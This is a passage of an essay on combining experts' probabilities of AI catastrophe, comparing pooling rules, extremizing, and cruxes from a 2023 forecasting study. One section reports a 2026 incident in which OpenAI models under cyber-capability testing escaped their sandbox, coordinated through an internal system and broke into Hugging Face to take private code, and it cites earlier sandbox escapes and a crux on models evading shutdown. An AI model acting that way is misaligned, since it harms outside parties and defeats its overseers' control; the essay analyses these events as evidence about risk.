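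A single answer of 0% makes the logarithmic pool zero, because the pool multiplies the answers together. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, at least one in twenty researchers answered 0%, so the logarithmic pool of the raw answers would be zero even though the mean was 16.2%. Many of those researchers probably meant "very unlikely", and an analyst would have to guess how unlikely. Suppose 95 people say 10% and five say 0%. Replacing the zeros with 0.1% gives a pool of 8.1%, with one in a million 5.9%, and with one in a trillion 3.0%.

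The choice of rule matters much less when experts roughly agree. If two experts give probabilities of 15% and 20%, the linear pool is 17.5% and the logarithmic pool is 17.4%.

Both pools also have a guaranteed advantage over picking one group at random and using its forecast. Under the Brier score, the linear pool's 10.06% will score about 0.01 better than the random pick does on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The logarithmic pool has a similar guarantee under the logarithmic score. These guarantees don't help anyone choose between the two pools, since both scores reward honest forecasts.

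### What a good rule should do

Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) compares pooling rules by the formal requirements each one meets. One requirement is unanimity, meaning that if everyone has the same probabilities, the pool should too. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all meet it.

Another requirement is that the pooled probability of an event shouldn't depend on how finely the questionnaire divides up the possibilities. Suppose the two groups split their probabilities of catastrophe like this:

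| | Extinction | Other catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.11% | 0.01% | 99.88% |
| Worried group | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 1.06% | 9.01% | 89.94% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.52% | 0.47% | 99.01% |

The linear pool still gives catastrophe about 10% in total. The logarithmic pool's figure falls from 1.7% to 1.0%, although no expert has changed their mind. Someone who wanted a lower figure could get one by adding a category to the questionnaire.

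Pooling each event separately doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled probabilities may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay that defends the linear pool, gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.4%. Taking the median gives each outcome 25%, for a total of 75%.

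The linear pool can fail in a similar way if an expert's weight varies from one outcome to another, as when someone trusts AI researchers on some outcomes and virologists on others. Suppose an AI researcher gives 60% to a disaster caused by AI, 10% to one with another cause and 30% to no disaster, while a virologist swaps the first two figures. Trusting each of them completely on their own subject gives 60% to each kind of disaster, a total of 120%, which is impossible if only one can happen. A coherent alternative is to split the question into steps. For example, people could multiply the AI researcher's probability that AI will be able to design a deadly virus by the virologist's probability that such a virus would cause a catastrophe.

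Dietrich and List also discuss whether a pool should preserve independence. Suppose both groups think that an AI catastrophe and a large nuclear war are unrelated, and the worried group gives nuclear war 10% while the other gives it 1%. The linear pool gives 10.06% to the AI catastrophe, 5.5% to the war and 1.0% to both. If the two were unrelated under the pool, the probability of both would be 10.06% × 5.5%, or 0.55%. The pool connects them because an AI catastrophe would suggest that the worried group understands the world better, which would raise the probability of nuclear war too. That seems reasonable, and Dietrich and List doubt that a pool should always preserve independence, especially when the independence is accidental rather than causal.

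The logarithmic pool preserves independence if the only possibilities are the four combinations of war or no war with AI catastrophe or no AI catastrophe. It can fail to preserve independence if someone divides those combinations further, for example by separating long wars from short ones.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

A further requirement has the awkward name of external Bayesianity. If everyone learns the same thing and agrees on its likelihood ratio, it shouldn't matter whether they update their probabilities before or after pooling them. Suppose both groups learn that a new model hid its aims from testers, which in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 3 (60% against 20%):

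| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| Update first, then pool | 21.6% | 4.9% |

The logarithmic pool meets the requirement, but the linear pool doesn't. Dietrich and List point out that when a pooling method doesn't meet it, someone could influence the result by choosing when to release information.

Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for this reason but misdescribes external Bayesianity, which concerns the order of pooling and updating, as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. That order matters under both linear and logarithmic pooling. If an analyst averages two experts' probabilities and then averages the result with a third expert's, the third expert gets half the weight.

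The linear pool's failure is less serious than it looks, because it comes from keeping the weights fixed when the discovery is also evidence about which group to trust. Beforehand, the worried group would have given the discovery a 28% chance and the sceptics 20%. If the groups began with equal weight, the worried group should now have a weight of about 58%. Updating first and then pooling with this new weight gives 25.1%, the same as pooling first and then updating.

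These are the results for all four requirements:

| Rule | Unanimity | Unaffected by splitting events | Preserves independence | External Bayesianity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Logarithmic pool | Yes | No | Only in simple cases | Yes |
| Median | Yes | No | No | Only for one yes-or-no question with an odd number of answers |
| One chosen expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

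No rule that gives weight to more than one person meets all these conditions. János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that respect unanimity and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on people's probabilities for that event. McConway also showed that the second condition is equivalent to the result not depending on how the questionnaire splits events. But unless one person gets all the weight, a linear pool can fail to preserve independence and can violate external Bayesianity.

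Dietrich and List conclude that no single rule suits every situation, and they refer readers to a 1986 review by Christian Genest and James Zidek for a fuller comparison of the linear and logarithmic pools. The choice of rule has to depend on how the experts reached their probabilities.

### When one group is right and nobody knows which

The linear pool is correct if exactly one expert's model is right, the others add no useful information, and nobody knows which expert it is. The result then follows from the law of total probability, the ordinary rule for averaging over possibilities:

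P(catastrophe) = P(sceptics are right) × 0.12% + P(worried group is right) × 20%

This gives 10.06% if each group is equally likely to be right, and 4.1% if the worried group has only a one-in-five chance. To get the logarithmic pool's 1.7%, the worried group's chance of being right would have to be about 8%. So someone who thinks one of the two groups is right, but can't tell which, would be mistaken to adopt 1.7%.

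Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be a fair procedure, for instance when a committee owes each member an equal say, but that it doesn't make good use of the members' information. They prefer the logarithmic pool when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, though they admit that nobody has a fully compelling argument from formal requirements that singles out that pool.

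The logarithmic pool makes most sense if the answers are noisy estimates, based on the same evidence, of the one correct probability given that evidence. If each person's error is as likely to multiply the odds by a given factor as to divide them by it, averaging the logarithms of the odds tends to cancel the errors.

The disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups doesn't look much like random error. They began with rival assumptions about how the world changes, and long discussion changed neither side's view much. For these two groups, 10% therefore seems easier to defend than 1.7%, provided whoever is combining the estimates considers both groups equally likely to be right. Both might also be wrong, and the calculation needs to give that possibility its own probability.

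A person can't tell from the numbers alone which situation they are in. In the discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is about one in 100, which would make the tickets look like a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million, which is much more sensible.

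Another commenter describes a question with the same answers, about whether a person will catch, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people work out how rarely a sequence of that length would occur by chance, and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. Here the linear pool is much closer to the right answer.

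### When experts have different evidence

If experts start from the same probability and then collect independent evidence, averaging their answers wastes information. Someone who knows the starting point can combine the evidence by multiplying:

pooled odds = first expert's odds × second expert's odds / starting odds

The division is necessary because both experts' answers already include the starting odds, which should count only once. For experts at 15% and 20%, the result depends heavily on where they started:

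| Shared starting probability | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 50% | 4% |

If both experts started at 10%, each found evidence that raised their estimate, and combining that evidence gives 28%. In the third row, the expert who says 20% learned nothing, so the combined probability is the other expert's 15%. If both started at 50%, as in the last row, each found strong evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined probability is 4.2%. This is lower than either expert's answer and matches the result of Dempster's rule for these two experts.

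Unanimity requires that when experts all give the same probability, the combined answer is that probability. This is a bad requirement when the experts have different evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both say 25%. If they were both at 50% before seeing their evidence, the combined answer is 10%, and if they were both at 10%, it is 50%.

This method is hard to use for AI catastrophe, because experts have read many of the same papers and never agreed on a starting probability. Applied to 0.12% and 20%, it would give 23% if the starting probability were 0.1%, and 0.03% if it were 50%. It would also double-count any evidence the two groups share.

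In most real groups, the members' evidence partly overlaps. In principle, an analyst could treat the whole set of answers as evidence and update on it, as with the ten experts who had read the same report. That requires knowing how likely each pattern of answers would be both if a catastrophe were coming and if it weren't. Dietrich and List doubt that anyone could build such a detailed model in practice, or get a group to agree on it.

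### Pushing the average away from 50%

Extremizing is a simpler correction for evidence that experts don't share. The analyst first pools the probabilities and then pushes the result further from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where *p* is the pooled probability and *a* sets the strength of the push. This is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2.5, a pooled 60% becomes 73%. If *a* is 1, nothing changes, and if it is below 1, the result moves towards 50%.

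One reason to extremize is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 99%, an error can raise a forecast by at most 1 percentage point but can lower it by much more, so errors pull the linear pool towards the middle. The median doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on how many forecasts are too high and how many are too low. Baron and colleagues were therefore surprised to find that extremizing improved the median too.

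They explain this with a second reason, which is that forecasters know they are missing information, so each sensibly stays closer to 50%. If many people say 60%, each with a different piece of evidence, someone who knew all the evidence could be much more confident. In Baron and colleagues' model, missing information multiplies each forecaster's log odds by a fraction *c*, and setting *a* to 1/*c* undoes this. Forecasters who already have all the available information have no reason to stay closer to 50%, so *c* and *a* are both 1 and no correction is needed.

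Extremizing can also make a forecast worse. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were already far too confident.

The main difficulty in extremizing a probability of AI catastrophe is deciding which direction is more extreme. The usual formula treats 50% as the neutral point, so with *a* = 2.5 it turns the linear pool's 10.06% into 0.4%. But if the experts had all started from 1%, their evidence would have moved them up to about 10%, and the correction should raise the figure further. Applying the same power to the change in odds since that starting point gives about 80%. Extremizing therefore depends on the starting probability, just as multiplication does, even though the usual formula doesn't include it explicitly.

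Experts on AI risk also share much of their evidence, which suggests a value of *a* close to 1. Without a measure of how much evidence they hold separately, an analyst has little reason to extremize a p(doom).

### Which pools have been most accurate?

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, compared pooling rules using more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events whose outcomes are now known. Their method combines forecasts as log odds and has one adjustable number that controls extremizing, which moves the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The method was more accurate than several widely used rules.

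Results from the forecasting site Metaculus point the same way. On 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the Brier scores were:

| Rule | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with *a* = 1.55 | 0.111 |

The value of 1.55 was the best in hindsight, so the last score is somewhat flattering. The rules differed only modestly. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.230, so all four rules achieved most of the available improvement. Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice between the three plain averages. Without that weighting, the linear pool scored 0.138 and the geometric mean of odds 0.130.

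The Metaculus results also show how unreliable a fixed amount of extremizing can be. On a slightly smaller set of questions, extremizing with *a* = 2.5 gave a worse logarithmic score than not extremizing at all. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 but much less so afterwards, so a correction that suited their early forecasts would have been too strong for later ones.

### Do these results apply to extinction?

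The accuracy results favour the geometric mean of odds over the linear pool, but mostly on questions where the two give similar answers. When individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two methods usually differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. For the worried and sceptical groups, the linear pool gives a probability six times as high as the geometric mean of odds, and few of the resolved questions would have involved so large a gap.

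Part of the geometric mean's success may also come from the kind of questions people ask. Only 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", and users tended to overestimate how often interesting events would happen. When most forecasts are below 50%, the geometric mean of odds tends to give a lower figure than the linear pool, so it partly corrects this overestimation. Forecasters may or may not overestimate the probability of extinction in the same way. Without resolved cases, nobody can measure the error or choose a suitable correction.

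Averaging log odds (taking the geometric mean of the odds) also works well when the people with extreme answers know more. A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who all watch the same situation develop but stop watching at different times. Those who watch longest learn most and tend to give answers closer to 0% or 100%. Averaging log odds gives their answers more influence, and in the simulation it usually beat averaging probabilities. Election forecasting is similar, because forecasts approach 0% or 100% as election day gets closer.

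But an extreme probability doesn't always reflect more knowledge. The essay itself gives the example of 20 coin tosses. One expert gives every sequence of heads and tails the same probability, about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence 10%. The second expert's figure is much less extreme, yet only that expert claims to know something unusual about the coin. Similarly, someone who starts from a very low probability of AI catastrophe could see 20% as the more informed answer, while someone who starts at 50% could see 0.12% as more informed.

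Averaging is also less useful when experts make the same mistakes. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) compares many pooling methods on forecasts from geopolitical tournaments and separates their effects on bias, information and noise. Noise is random error, and averaging reduces it because some people guess too high and others too low. Bias is an error that the whole group shares. If every expert's odds are three times too high, the geometric mean of their odds will also be three times too high, however many experts there are. Forecasters can discover and correct a shared bias on questions that resolve, but a bias about extinction could last indefinitely.

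The accuracy results are therefore only weak evidence for preferring 1.7% to 10%. They are better evidence for using log odds on shorter-term questions about AI, such as whether a model will reach a certain score by next year.

### What an average leaves out

An average of about 10% could come from 100 people who all say about 10%, or from 50 who say 0.12% and 50 who say 20%, none of whom believes the average. The median can be even more misleading when opinion forms two clusters. With 51 sceptics and 50 worried experts, the median is 0.12%, but if one sceptic changes sides, it becomes 20%.

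The result also depends on who is invited. The linear pool would be 2.1% if a survey reached nine sceptics for every worried expert, and 18% if that ratio were reversed. A change in a survey's average from one year to the next may therefore reflect a different mix of people, even if nobody has changed their mind. Giving the two groups equal weight avoids this problem, but assumes that they are equally likely to be right.

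Reporting the whole range is one way to keep the disagreement visible. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of these methods, covers pooling through imprecise probabilities. For the two groups, the range would run from 0.12% to 20%. It wouldn't show whether people were spread evenly across the range or gathered at its ends, so a graph of the individual answers would be more informative.

An average also discards the reasons behind the estimates. A policymaker who receives only "10%" can't tell that the sceptics and the worried group start from conflicting assumptions, or ask what each group expects to see in the next few years if it is right.

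## What evidence would change the estimates, and by how much?

A policymaker who wants to narrow the gap between 20% and 0.12%, rather than average the two figures, needs a crux, which is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. Ideally, the answer would also come soon. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such questions with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI.

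### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

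The worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. (The 25% and 0.1% that some writers, including Lohn, give for these groups are the starting figures.) The debate itself probably changed the estimates even less than these figures suggest. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the political reaction to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.

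Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end of the study, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. But the sceptics' list left out an important one, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The worried group had argued that humanity survives only if many things go right, which parallels the sceptics' own argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

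The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics thought the world was too complicated for such arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the worried participants thought it was the claim that people would go on surviving alongside something cleverer than themselves.

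One reader of the summary suggested that the worried group has to rely on theory, because no AI catastrophe has happened and anyone who predicts one has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is a fair reason to discount the worried group's case, but it doesn't by itself justify an estimate of 0.12%.

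### The disagreement is partly about dates

Participants also estimated when AI might cause any of a wider set of severe harms, such as the loss of half the population. These were the median probabilities:

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Medians of separate questions need not add up. The two groups nearly agree over the whole period, but the worried group expects the trouble this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next ten centuries.

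Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind software and some important tasks to still require people. They also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with the worried group's 4%.

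Disagreement about dates doesn't fully explain the gap between the two groups. The sceptics' median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the other group. The sceptics saw no good reason to expect AI to develop goals that would lead it to do that.

### The best crux the study found

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The question that most reduced disagreement among participants was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. METR is an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

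Rosenberg and colleagues worked out the effect on all 121 possible pairs of one worried participant and one sceptic. The pair in the middle, under the aliases Yael and Blake, gave these answers:

| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe at the start | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
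| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

The study's best crux would bring Yael and Blake closer together only if testers don't find the abilities. In that case, the gap between their estimates would shrink from 22.7 to about 19 points. If testers do find them, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because Yael would become more worried and Blake's estimate would hardly change. Assuming a 22% chance that testers find the abilities, which lies between the pair's own estimates, the gap should shrink by about 1 point on average.

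Many popular topics would change the estimates less. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, or if the government required companies to test AI before release. Each group said it would learn most from people on its own side changing their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant would lower theirs to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

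These results come from only 22 people, and most of their answers about each crux took ten minutes or less. There may be better cruxes that nobody in the study thought of.

### Why nobody can expect to become more worried

A crux can't be expected to move a coherent person in a particular direction, because today's credence has to equal the weighted average of the credences that the possible answers would lead to. Writing C for catastrophe and E for the event in question,

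P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

Yael's answers obey this rule:

0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

Suppose Yael had planned to rise to 30.5% after a "yes" but stay at 22.9% after a "no". The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, would then be 25.3%, which should have been Yael's estimate from the start. Anyone who would raise their estimate after bad news has to lower it, at least slightly, when the bad news doesn't come.

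By the same rule, the expected 1-point convergence comes from Blake expecting Yael's estimate to fall, which Yael doesn't expect. If we use Yael's 31.5% chance of a "yes", the average gap stays at 22.7 points. If we use Blake's 15%, it shrinks by almost 2 points.

Someone with a very low probability of catastrophe should also think it unlikely that good evidence will ever raise that probability much. At 0.12%, they can give at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching 20% on good evidence, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. A sceptic at 0.12% who sees a one-in-twenty chance that the next few years will convince them it's 20% should already be at 1% or more.

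But the rule fixes only the average, so a sceptic can coherently expect to become slightly less worried after each quiet year, as long as they also see a small chance of becoming much more worried.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* argues that many people who call the risk small would admit they'd be frightened if they were face to face with AI far more capable than any human. If they expect such AI to arrive and think their fear would be justified, they should be more worried now. For example, suppose someone gives a 70% chance that such AI arrives by 2050 and expects to put the risk of catastrophe at 15% once it does. Their probability of catastrophe today should be at least 10.5% (70% of 15%), even if they would lower it to zero if such AI never came. If they say 1% today, they have to change that number or one of the other two.

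Carlsmith thinks people's gut feelings tend to respond to what they can see, while their reasoning can also use forecasts. His argument for updating now on alarm people expect to feel later works only if that alarm would be a reasonable response to evidence. People can feel terrified on a glass floor high above a street without learning anything about how strong the glass is. Similarly, a person who expects to panic about AI but thinks the panic would be a mistake has no reason to change their credence today. Someone might also expect the first superhuman systems to be obedient, in which case meeting them would be reassuring.

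### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* (Metz) reports that the company had lowered the models' safeguards and prompted them to pursue "advanced exploitation". The models were supposed to work inside a sandbox, a closed test environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get secret information that would help them in the test.

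*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's technical report. According to the report, the AI agents turned an internal software system into a message board and coordinated without human direction. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

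We can judge how strong this evidence is by comparing how likely the incident was under two views. On the worried view, capable AI tends to pursue its goals in ways nobody intended, and developers struggle to stop it. On the relaxed view, AI remains a tool, and its failures are engineering faults that people find and fix. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% if the worried view is right and 0.12% if the relaxed view is right. Suppose also that, on the worried view, a break-in like this one was 80% likely by the end of 2026. The table shows how the incident changes two people's probabilities of catastrophe. The first person initially gave each view a 50% chance of being right, so their probability of catastrophe was 10.1%. The second gave the worried view a 1% chance, so theirs was 0.32%.

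| Chance of the break-in on the relaxed view | Likelihood ratio | Undecided person, from 10.1% | Sceptical person, from 0.32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 10.1% | 0.32% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 11.5% | 0.38% |
| 20% | 4 | 16.0% | 0.89% |
| 5% | 16 | 18.8% | 2.9% |

In the third row, the undecided person's odds on the worried view go from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. Their probability of catastrophe is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0.12% = 16.0%. No break-in, however shocking, could raise it above 20%, the probability of catastrophe under the worried view. With the same figures, a year without a break-in should have lowered it to 4.1%.

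### Why the two sides draw different lessons

People who play down the incident think it was likely on either view. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects that the word "rogue" leads people to confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system carrying out a task that people gave it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that commentators uncritically accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were. If a company removes a model's safeguards, tells it to hack and puts it in an insecure sandbox, a break-in isn't very surprising.

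OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* favours a lower row of the table. The company first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The incident is still informative under Khlaaf's explanation, because a reward that leads a model to rob another company is one of the things the worried side has been predicting.

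How much the incident should change an estimate depends on how it is described. On both views, it was close to certain that a model told to hack would find something to hack. It was much less likely on the relaxed view, which relies on people catching faults early, that agents would coordinate an attack on an outside company for days and that their developer would take about a week to notice. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models properly during tests, and that the executives went ahead anyway. This is evidence of human carelessness, whatever the models were trying to do, and careless developers make most kinds of AI disaster more likely.

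Forecasts from the 2023 study, made before anyone knew about the incident, offer a rough check. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2030, a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system sought power, for instance by hacking or getting around its developer's limits. The worried group's median was 30% and the sceptics' was 5%, a likelihood ratio of 6. These were ten-minute forecasts, and the break-in doesn't settle the question, which also requires an attempt to disable or destroy the system. But the forecasts suggest that sceptics used to find this sort of behaviour more surprising than some of them do now.

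A ratio much above 6 is hard to defend given OpenAI's lowered safeguards and its prompts, and so is a ratio of 1 given its slow response. A range of 1.3 to 6 would move the undecided person's estimate to between 11.5% and 17%, and the sceptical person's to between 0.38% and 1.3%.

People who expected the break-in have less reason to change their estimates. Zvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* lists months of earlier sandbox escapes and warnings that something like this was likely. If someone thought an event was 80% likely, its occurrence can multiply their probability of catastrophe by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, so an estimate of 20% could rise to no more than 25%. A worried person who expected the incident and a sceptic who considers it an ordinary fault can therefore both keep roughly their old estimates, and each may think the other is refusing to learn from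 it.

A warning doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely. The 2023 study asked about two AI disasters before 2030, the second larger than the first. The worried participants' median probability of an existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour, which was lower than the probability they had started with. The answers varied widely, but one reason to become less worried is that frightening events can provoke a useful response.

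People are still deciding how to respond to the Hugging Face incident. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues for a coordinated slowdown and reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agrees that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" but concludes that companies need much better tests and sandboxes. If either response succeeds, that will also be evidence, and it should lower the estimates.

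### Should faster progress raise the estimate?

Most evidence about AI arrives less dramatically, as systems improve faster or slower than people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how its panel responded to nine months of such evidence. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panel members forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture is at 9 and the rise of humans is at 10. These are the average forecasts of people who answered both times:

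| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts halved, far more than it narrowed on extinction after eight weeks of debate. But about three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more.

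Even the new forecasts may have been too cautious. The panel also predicted METR's time horizon for the end of 2026. This is the length of the longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

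Even a large surprise of this kind may change the probability of catastrophe only a little. Suppose someone accepts the panel's medians for 2100 (10% if progress is rapid, 2% if it is slow) and ignores the cases in between. If they raise the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 50%, their probability of catastrophe rises from 4% to 6%.

AI can also become more important without becoming more dangerous. Silver's scale measures the size of AI's effects, whether good or bad, and 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years. In the 2023 study, participants disagreed about how an economic boom, with world output growing more than 15% in one year, would affect the risk. Ten said it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no difference. Some of the eight thought such growth would show that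 people had learned to control very powerful AI.

Participants in the same study also estimated the probability that AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, as it now appears to have done with Navier–Stokes. The sceptics said 20% and the worried group 10%. Asked how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if this happened, the sceptics gave a median of 0.12% and the worried group 20%, the same as their medians at the end of the study.

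How much someone should raise a low estimate in response to faster AI progress depends on why the estimate was low. Someone who expects people to keep control of AI, however capable it becomes, has little reason to raise their estimate when AI solves famous problems, but someone who thought dangerous AI was centuries away has more. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome at 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the century after that. If they came to believe that AI was developing a century ahead of their schedule, and nothing else changed, they would have to move most of that 12% into this century.

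## What does a middling probability of catastrophe justify doing?

People who have weighed the evidence may still put the probability of AI catastrophe between 5% and 50%. The surveyed AI researchers' median of 10% and the worried group's 20% both fall in that range. Such numbers sound alarming, but they aren't enough on their own to decide whether to fund research, halt AI development or speed it up.

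### Two mistakes about uncertainty

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander argues that it is a mistake to conclude that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out. He is answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what the aliens wanted, but few people would find that reassuring.

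A better version of Cowen's argument is that societies have often adopted powerful technologies without knowing what would follow, and have mostly gained. But this is a base rate, so applying it to AI requires a reason to class AI with fire rather than with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Cowen also points out that it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how it holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism. That could justify lowering an estimate, but not ignoring the danger.

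The opposite mistake is to treat ignorance as a reason for 50%. Alexander does this in the same essay, although his own 33% for extinction comes from thinking about AI in particular. A government that gave 50% to every danger it didn't understand would have no way to decide which of them to spend money on.

### Why this is not Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. If you give the promise even a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept, handing over the wallet saves a thousand lives in expectation. If you still hesitate, the stranger can promise to save more. Most people conclude that something is wrong with basing decisions on tiny probabilities of vast stakes.

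Some arguments about extinction do resemble the mugging. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom quotes an older claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That reduction would save an expected 82 of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today. Nearly all the rest of the value comes from people who might live in the future. Haggstrom was "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally.

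A 5% chance is not tiny in this sense. About 41,000 people a year die on American roads, according to figures in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, so each American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying that way over a decade. That risk is enough to justify seat belts. The stakes don't have to be astronomical to justify precautions either, since the deaths of people now alive would be bad enough.

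The objection can also be made against individual contributions, because one person's donation or research project might change the probability of catastrophe by only a billionth. But many worthwhile acts, such as voting, have a small chance of making a difference. Such acts should be judged by the evidence that they work. The mugger offers none, whereas a safety researcher can usually explain how a project would help, and others can check the explanation.

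### How much an act changes the risk

An act is worth taking if

reduction in risk × loss from the catastrophe > cost of the act + benefits forgone

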